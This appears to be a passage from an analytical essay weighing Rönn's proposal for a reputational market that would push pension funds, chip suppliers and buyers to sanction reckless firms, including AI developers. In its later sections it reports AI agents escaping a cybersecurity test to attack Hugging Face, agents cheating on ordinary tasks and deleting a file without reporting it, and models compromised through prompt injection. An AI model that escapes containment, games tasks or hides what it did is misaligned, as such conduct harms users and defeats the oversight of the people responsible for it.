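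He also writes that investors with 90 per cent of the world's managed assets have committed to the UN Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a voluntary code, and that pension funds are the main reason. PRI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts signatories' assets at $139.6 trillion in March 2025. If that is 90 per cent, the world's managed assets total about $155 trillion. OECD pension assets would then be about 45 per cent of the total, so Rönn's two claims are at least compatible. The signatories' share would be lower if PRI's total counts some money twice, once for the fund that owns it and again for the manager the fund hires.

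Pension funds were a small minority of the 5,261 signatories. Investment managers accounted for 4,018, and only 748 were asset owners, a category that includes pension funds, insurers and endowments. PRI reports that 380 asset owners completed its full questionnaire in 2025 and that 43 per cent of them were pension funds. The 380 had $15.6 trillion in total, less than a quarter of the OECD pension total. But around 90 per cent of these asset owners hired outside managers for at least some of their money, and a manager that wants their business has a reason to sign. This makes Rönn's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

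Signing is also a weak commitment. In its 2024 reporting cycle, PRI found 109 signatories that fell short of its minimum requirements. It gives signatories two years to improve, and it expelled none that year for falling short. Some evidence suggests that asset owners care more than the managers they hire, since 41 per cent of owners had taken a dispute with a company public, compared with 21 per cent of managers.

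A pension fund still has a free-rider problem, like the fishers in the fishers' dilemma. If it gives up a profitable investment to prevent a catastrophe, its own members bear the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Rönn's argument about the world in 30 years gives pension funds as a group a reason to act, but gives any single fund much less reason.

Selling shares is also a milder sanction than cutting off supplies. When a fund sells, another investor buys, and the company has as much money as before. The sale hurts the company if it lowers the share price and the company needs to issue new shares. A company that pays for its expansion out of profits may be barely affected. Funds that keep their shares can vote against directors. Lenders can refuse new loans, which a company in need of cash would find harder to ignore.

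Pension funds are also concentrated in a few countries. The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Global Pension Assets Study* (2026) estimates that 22 large markets have $68.3 trillion in pension assets, with 91 per cent of it in seven countries. The United States alone has 65.8 per cent, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canada's pension assets surge to 165% of GDP as global concentration deepens*. Rönn's anchor would therefore depend heavily on American politics and law.

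### The carbon precedent

Rönn argues that pressure from investors already travels along value chains in carbon accounting, which divides a company's greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. For a bakery, they would be:

- **Scope 1:** emissions from its own operations, such as the gas it burns in its ovens.
- **Scope 2:** emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys.
- **Scope 3:** all other emissions in its value chain, from growing the wheat to disposing of the packaging.

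Rönn told Clearer Thinking that, on average, about 90 per cent of a company's emissions are in its supply and value chains. A bakery that promises to reach net zero across all three scopes, meaning that it adds no greenhouse gases overall, therefore has to press its miller to cut emissions. If the miller makes a similar promise, it has to press the farmer. In Rönn's account, this is how national climate targets in Europe and America affect factories in India and China.

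Rönn's company, Normative, built a product around this. In its Carbon Network, which started in late 2023, customers encourage their suppliers to join its platform and manage their own emissions. Rönn writes that each client has invited 19 suppliers on average, and that thousands of companies are now working to reduce their emissions as a result. He credits this to large banks and pension funds at the top of the chain.

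An invitation reduces emissions only if the supplier accepts it, measures its emissions, finds something to change and pays for the change. Rönn gives no figure for how many suppliers did all of this or how much they cut, and as Normative's founder he has a stake in the answer.

Even a real fall in a customer's Scope 3 emissions may do nothing for the climate. Suppose one steelmaker emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and another emits one. A carmaker that buys 1,000 tonnes of steel a year switches from the first to the second and reports that its emissions fell by 1,000 tonnes. If the cleaner steelmaker had no spare capacity, it must have turned away another buyer, who now buys from the dirtier one. Total emissions are the same because the two buyers have only swapped suppliers.

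A reputational market could fail if firms that care about their scores dealt with one another while low scorers traded with firms that don't care. A boycott would change a low scorer's behaviour only if it took away business the company couldn't replace.

Another problem is that companies often estimate Scope 3 emissions by multiplying what they spend on a product by an industry average. A miller that halves its emissions then makes no difference to the bakery's total, so the bakery has no reason to prefer it. Getting suppliers to report their own data, as the Carbon Network tries to do, is a sensible response.

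Rönn's other precedent is ESG ratings. He told The Jim Rutt Show that companies started to care about these because pension funds did, and that the concern then spread to the companies' suppliers. This is decent evidence that pension funds can make companies care about a rating, but Rönn has a low opinion of ESG ratings, so it does little to show that companies then behave better.

### Penalties for joining a boycott

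Rönn's rule punishes firms that fail to sanction a low scorer. Texas has done the opposite, with a 2021 law that bars public bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels. The state blacklisted BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, over its ESG practices and took it off the list in 2025. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes the firm's almost completely successful efforts to win back the state's Republican leaders. In May 2026 BlackRock's chief executive joined the governor to announce a $30 million gift to train electricians.

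Such a law changes the supplier's calculation. Suppose that dropping the $4 billion customer would also cost the supplier $3 billion in state contracts. The total cost would then be $7 billion, more than the $6 billion expected loss from a 20 per cent risk of losing the $30 billion partner. The risk would have to exceed about 23 per cent to justify dropping the customer. A government can therefore act as an anchor for the opposite norm without a betting market.

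Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026) reports that Republican leaders have targeted BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street so often that the three managers have retreated from ESG in the United States. PRI's rate of departures, however, stayed within its normal range in the year to March 2025. It lost 429 signatories and gained 344, and signatories' total assets grew by about 9 per cent. Those figures predate Vanguard's promise to leave PRI, which was part of a legal settlement.

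### Could a boycott break competition law?

A company can usually choose its customers, but firms that agree with one another to restrict trade may break competition law. *Texas v. BlackRock*, the lawsuit that Vanguard settled, tests how far that law applies to investors with climate goals.

Eleven states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, and the number later rose to thirteen. They allege that the three firms used their shares in competing coal producers to push those producers to mine less, and that this raised prices. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary, *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the judge found enough circumstantial evidence to suggest an agreement between the firms. That evidence included their joining a climate initiative at around the same time and their "shared moral imperative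 to combat climate change". The states have yet to prove their claims, because at that stage a court decides only whether they are plausible.

The states suing BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street say that pressure from shareholders reduced coal output and raised prices in some markets between 2019 and 2022. If they are right, Rönn has some evidence that investors can change what companies do. But coal output can fall for other reasons, such as cheap gas. BlackRock, which as a defendant has to play down its influence, called the theory "absurd" in ESG Today's *Texas Judge Greenlights Multi-State Lawsuit Accusing BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street*.

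Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied that it had done anything unlawful. For five years, its American funds may not press companies to reduce carbon emissions, and may not sell shares, or threaten to, in order to change what a company does. That removes the kind of leverage Rönn wants investors to use. But Vanguard must also make reasonable efforts to let investors choose how to vote their shares, so a pension fund that invests through Vanguard could still use its votes to influence companies.

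Perera (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*, reports that BlackRock and State Street were still asking the judge to narrow the claims in May 2026. They argue that too many other markets lie between their investments and household electricity prices. The politics may also change. Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reports that a Democrat won the November 2026 election for attorney general of Texas, whose office led the suit, although the other states could continue without Texas.

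Rönn's scheme could run into the same difficulty over what counts as an agreement, even though a supplier that drops one customer is in a different position from investors who own shares in several competing producers. The safest design would have an outside body publish the scores while each firm decided privately how to respond. But firms would then have little reason to expect others to join a boycott, and that expectation is what makes a boycott worthwhile. Public promises to shun low scorers would make the threat more credible, but they would also look much more like an agreement.

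The danger is probably smaller outside the United States. In *Guilt by (Climate) Association*, Hanawalt and Fitch (2026) criticise the states' case as imprecise. They also note that competition authorities in most advanced economies have endorsed some cooperation between competitors on sustainability, while American authorities have not. A reputational market could start in Europe, where the law is more permissive, but about two thirds of the pension money Rönn wants to anchor it is American.

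## How the scheme would apply to AI developers

Rönn uses an invented developer, Irresponsible AI Inc., to show how his proposal would apply to AI. The company's whole safety team resigns, and the press reports that it rushed its latest reasoning model to market without adequate testing. Traders raise their estimate of the probability that the company will enable a major terrorist attack within a year, and its score falls.

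The reputational risk then spreads along the chip supply chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, fears that its own score will fall if it keeps supplying the developer, Irresponsible AI. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company, for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. If TSMC keeps supplying the developer anyway, it also puts at risk ASML's score and the pension money that Rönn thinks ASML needs to develop its next machines. ASML therefore presses TSMC to cut ties with Irresponsible AI, which must reform or lose out to rivals that can still get chips.

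### Proving that a model caused an attack

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt asked how anyone would settle the bet. Somebody would have to define a terrorist attack, perhaps by a minimum number of deaths, and then show that the company's model had played a significant part. The attackers might have used a competitor's model, or the company's model might have contributed very little.

Rönn replied that police could seize an attacker's computer and find a chat log in which the attacker had tricked the model into explaining how to make a bomb. He conceded that causation is hard to prove in general, but expected markets to develop better conventions with practice.

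A chat log would be good evidence that the model helped, but it would not show that the attack would have failed without the model, since the attackers might have found the same instructions in a library. A market could use a narrower question, such as whether an official inquiry names the model among the attackers' sources. That would be easier to settle, but a model that tidied up the attackers' notes would count the same as one that designed their weapon.

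Conventions also improve through use on real cases, but mass-casualty attacks are rare. That rarity makes it hard even to tell good forecasters from bad. Suppose one trader puts the yearly chance of an attack at 4 per cent and another puts it at 0.4 per cent. Twenty-five years without an attack would be only about two and a half times as likely if the second trader were right as if the first were.

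Some AI incidents are easier to attribute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. A market could have settled a bet on that incident within a week, but it would have relied on OpenAI's confirmation. A developer whose model had helped terrorists would have much more reason to stay silent.

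### Betting on terrorism and extinction

A real-money market would face restrictions under American law. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the federal derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, ban contracts on events that involve terrorism, assassination or war if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2011, the Commission went further and adopted a regulation that barred exchanges from listing such contracts.

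Such rules have a practical purpose, because someone planning an attack could bet on it. Many people also find such bets disgusting. In 2003 the Pentagon dropped a planned market in Middle Eastern political events, which Hanson had helped design, almost as soon as two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. Rönn could avoid some of these problems by paying forecasters for accuracy, as Metaculus does in its contests, instead of taking bets.

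A bet on extinction, such as a contract that pays a dollar if AI kills everyone by 2030, is worthless even to a buyer who is certain it will happen, because she would not be alive to collect. Its price would stay near zero whatever traders believed about the risk.

One fix is to pay the pessimist first. She might receive $50 today and promise to repay $100 in 2030 if the world still exists. Ignoring interest, she breaks even on average if the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. But the other party has to trust her to repay, and small risks would be hard to infer from such loans. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction would add only about one percentage point to the interest rate, and doubts about the borrower could just as easily explain that increase.

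### When a sanction spoils the forecast

Even a forecast that traders could settle would become inaccurate if suppliers acted on it. Suppose Irresponsible AI has a 4 per cent chance of enabling an attack that would destroy 50,000 years of healthy life. The expected loss is 2,000 years, which adds 0.2 to the company's expected harm at Rönn's weight of 10 per cent per thousand years. If suppliers then cut off its chip supply and the chance falls to 0.4 per cent, the attack adds only 0.02.

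A trader who expects suppliers to cut the company off won't pay 4 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the attack happens. She thinks it is worth 0.4 cents, so she profits by selling, even though she believes the danger is real. But once the price falls to 0.4 cents, the company looks safe. Suppliers then have no reason to cut it off, and the true chance of an attack goes back to 4 per cent.

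Neither price can last if everyone knows how suppliers will respond. If their response is uncertain, the price may settle between the two. If there is a 50% chance that suppliers will cut the company off, the contract is worth 2.2 cents, and the score would reflect little more than half of the danger of continuing to supply the company.

Conditional bets, like Rutt's bet on BP's oil sales, could fix this. Traders would bet on whether an attack will happen if supply continues. A cut-off would cancel the bet, so expecting a cut-off would no longer be a reason to sell. A second bet would be on whether an attack will happen if supply stops. Suppliers could then compare the two prices, say 4 cents and 0.4 cents, to estimate how much a cut-off would reduce the chance of an attack.

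However, suppliers may know something that traders don't. Suppose the developer is equally likely to be reckless, with a 7 per cent chance of enabling an attack, or careful, with a 1 per cent chance. Traders expect TSMC to find out through a private audit and to cut the developer off if it is reckless. The bet on continued supply will then count only if the developer is careful, so it trades at 1 cent. The risk of supplying the developer without an audit is 4 per cent, so anyone who takes the price as a measure of that risk will underestimate it by three quarters.

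Research on decision markets, which use conditional bets to choose between actions, offers a demanding solution. Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) that the decision maker has to give every option some chance of being chosen at random, and pay more on bets about options that were unlikely to be chosen. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that TSMC would continue supply, a bet that counted only if it did so would have to pay 100 times as much. In about one in a hundred such cases, TSMC would also have to keep supplying a company it thought might help terrorists.

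### Could suppliers cut a developer off?

No chip supplier appears to have publicly refused to sell to an AI developer because of its safety record. The well-known refusals result from American export controls, which Rönn himself cites and which suppliers are legally required to follow.

Rönn's chain also leaves out some links. On The Jim Rutt Show he added Nvidia, which designs chips and has TSMC make them. Nvidia's chips often go to cloud companies, which rent them to developers. TSMC may therefore not know which chips will end up with Irresponsible AI. To keep chips from reaching it, TSMC would have to threaten Nvidia, one of its most important customers.

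A cut-off would also work slowly, because traders fear an attack within a year, using a model that the company has already released and can keep running on its existing chips. New chips matter more for training the next model. The fall from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent in the example above is therefore generous to Rönn.

It is doubtful that ASML depends on pension funds for money. It made a profit of €7.6 billion in 2024, so it can pay for research out of its sales. When it sought outside money for a new generation of machines in 2012, its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC provided it.

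Some suppliers own part of the developers they would have to punish. ASML announced in September 2025 that it would invest €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French developer, and Nvidia agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In the earlier example, the supplier would drop its $4 billion customer if its $30 billion partner was more than 13 per cent likely to leave. If the supplier also held a $10 billion stake in the customer, and cutting the customer off would halve the value of that stake, doing so would cost $9 billion in total and the threshold would rise to 30 per cent. A large shareholder can at least press privately for safer conduct.

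Rönn told Clearer Thinking that more or less two companies design the chips needed for AI. That understates the alternatives, since Google and Amazon design their own. Both still rely on TSMC to manufacture them, so their chips weaken Nvidia's position more than TSMC's.

China is a bigger gap in the scheme. In "The Great Bootstrap", Rönn hoped that mutual dependence would push the two sides to negotiate, because America and its allies dominate advanced chips while China and its allies control most of the raw materials. He thought this might even lead to a multinational consortium to build advanced AI. But by September 2025 he was telling Clearer Thinking that export controls had set China racing to build a completely independent chip industry. If it succeeds, a boycott by TSMC and ASML would put no pressure on Chinese developers.

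A supplier also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Refusing to supply its developer might prevent a successor, but anyone with suitable hardware could keep using the original.

### Do buyers respond to safety scores?

Customers who pay for AI models could also punish a bad record if they could compare developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026, lets them do this. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

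OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1 per cent, Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

People in a reputational market could bet on such measurements, and these bets would be much easier to settle than bets on terrorism. The market would still need a way to turn the measurements into a score for a whole company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, so Google's score would vary greatly depending on which of its models counted most. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the AI reads.

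Other testers may also rank the companies differently. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to cheat at least some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, whereas OpenAI's latest models do better than Anthropic's on Gray Swan's test. The institute tested older models on different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other. But a bet on a company's conduct next year would largely concern models it hasn't released yet.

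Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will make developers compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). No buyer is known to have dropped a model because of the tracker's results, though a few days is too soon to expect that.

Buyers have a selfish reason to avoid an agent that deletes their files, but much less reason to care about Gray Swan's tests of whether a model will help someone make chemical weapons, because the victims would mostly be other people. Rönn's penalty for dealing with low scorers is supposed to give buyers a selfish reason to care about those tests too.

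Nvidia has mixed incentives, because it would have to explain its own low score before it could refuse chips to low-scoring developers. It is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks, but it also makes Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the model that did worst on prompt injection. Attackers had a 94.3 per cent chance of compromising that model within 15 attempts.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

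A powerful buyer can also punish an AI developer for seeking limits on how its model is used, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic. The company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But in August, a federal court in California, ruling on a parallel designation under another law, had found that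 the government unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

The government's reasoning poses a problem for Rönn's proposal. An army can legitimately worry that a supplier could restrict or alter a product during a war. Governance nodes are useful to Rönn because they can refuse to do business, so a chip maker that joined a boycott on moral grounds could look like a security risk for the same reason. Participants in a reputational market might credit Anthropic for the limits it sought, but the company would still have lost the customer.

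### A model of media coverage

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a simpler reputation system, in which the media tell users which AI products are safe. Developers choose between a safe product, which costs more to make, and an unsafe one. Users can adopt every product, reject every product, pay for reports from an accurate outlet, or follow a free outlet that guesses at random. Over time, developers and users copy the strategies that earn more.

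In one of the paper's settings, a developer gains 0.4 when a user adopts its product, safety costs 0.1, and the accurate outlet is right 90 per cent of the time. The developer's average payoff per user is then:

| | Safe product | Unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| Users adopt everything | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Users follow the accurate outlet | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

Developers do better by being safe than by being reckless if users follow the accurate outlet, but the reverse is true if users trust everyone. With these figures, the outlet would have to be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time for safety to be worthwhile, even if every user followed it. The required accuracy rises with the cost of safety.

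A report costs users 0.05 in this setting, and once about 88 per cent of developers are safe, users do better to adopt everything without buying reports. Unsafe developers then multiply until the reports are worth buying again. A reputational market could go through the same cycle if its users stopped paying for forecasts whenever developers behaved well.

The outcome also depends on the starting mixture of strategies. With another set of costs, a population that started with half its developers safe kept cycling, while one that started with 45 per cent safe collapsed until every developer was unsafe and no user adopted anything. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than 1.17 million starting mixtures, and 38.6 per cent of them led to collapse. In simulations of smaller populations, where individuals occasionally try a new strategy at random, cooperation could recover even from a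 complete collapse.

This is decent support for the idea that good information can discipline developers without a regulator. But the model covers harm to a product's users and not to other people, so it supports only part of Rönn's scheme.

The paper also mentions that, after a Vox investigation, OpenAI removed contract terms that had stopped departing employees from criticising the company. Such terms could have hidden the information that Rönn's traders would need when a safety team resigned.

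### Rönn's work on tracking chips

Since the book, Rönn has worked more on hardware than on the market. "The Great Bootstrap" already proposed locks in chips that would stop anyone from training an uncertified model above a certain size. In September 2025, he told Clearer Thinking that a small program in a secure part of the chip could, in theory, check how a developer was training a model and stop the training.

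Rönn did not think this was realistic yet, because it is almost impossible to predict what a large neural network will do. Developers would first have to move from general systems to specialised tools such as chess engines, and he suspected that only a near-catastrophe would persuade them. His company, Lucid Computing, therefore started with the easier problem of tracking where chips are. He suggested that the United States could make tracking a condition of selling chips to data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia. That plan relies on a government's power to withhold exports and does not need a public score.

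One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to computers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a computer within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested.

Lucid's product now covers more than location. Its documentation, marked as a private alpha, describes "AI Passports", cryptographic certificates that show Lucid's customers and their users which safety measures are active while an AI system runs. Lucid also offers a tamper-evident record of checks and says it provides evidence for more than 36 sets of rules, including European data protection law. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that the company closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November 2026 and has its first commercial contracts.

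According to Nexithon Technologies, the passport also identifies the model that ran, which could help with Rutt's objection. If police found a terrorist's chat log, a matching receipt could confirm which model wrote the answers, but not whether those answers made the attack possible. The system covers only hardware that its owners have enrolled, so an attacker who ran a downloaded model on other hardware would leave no receipt.
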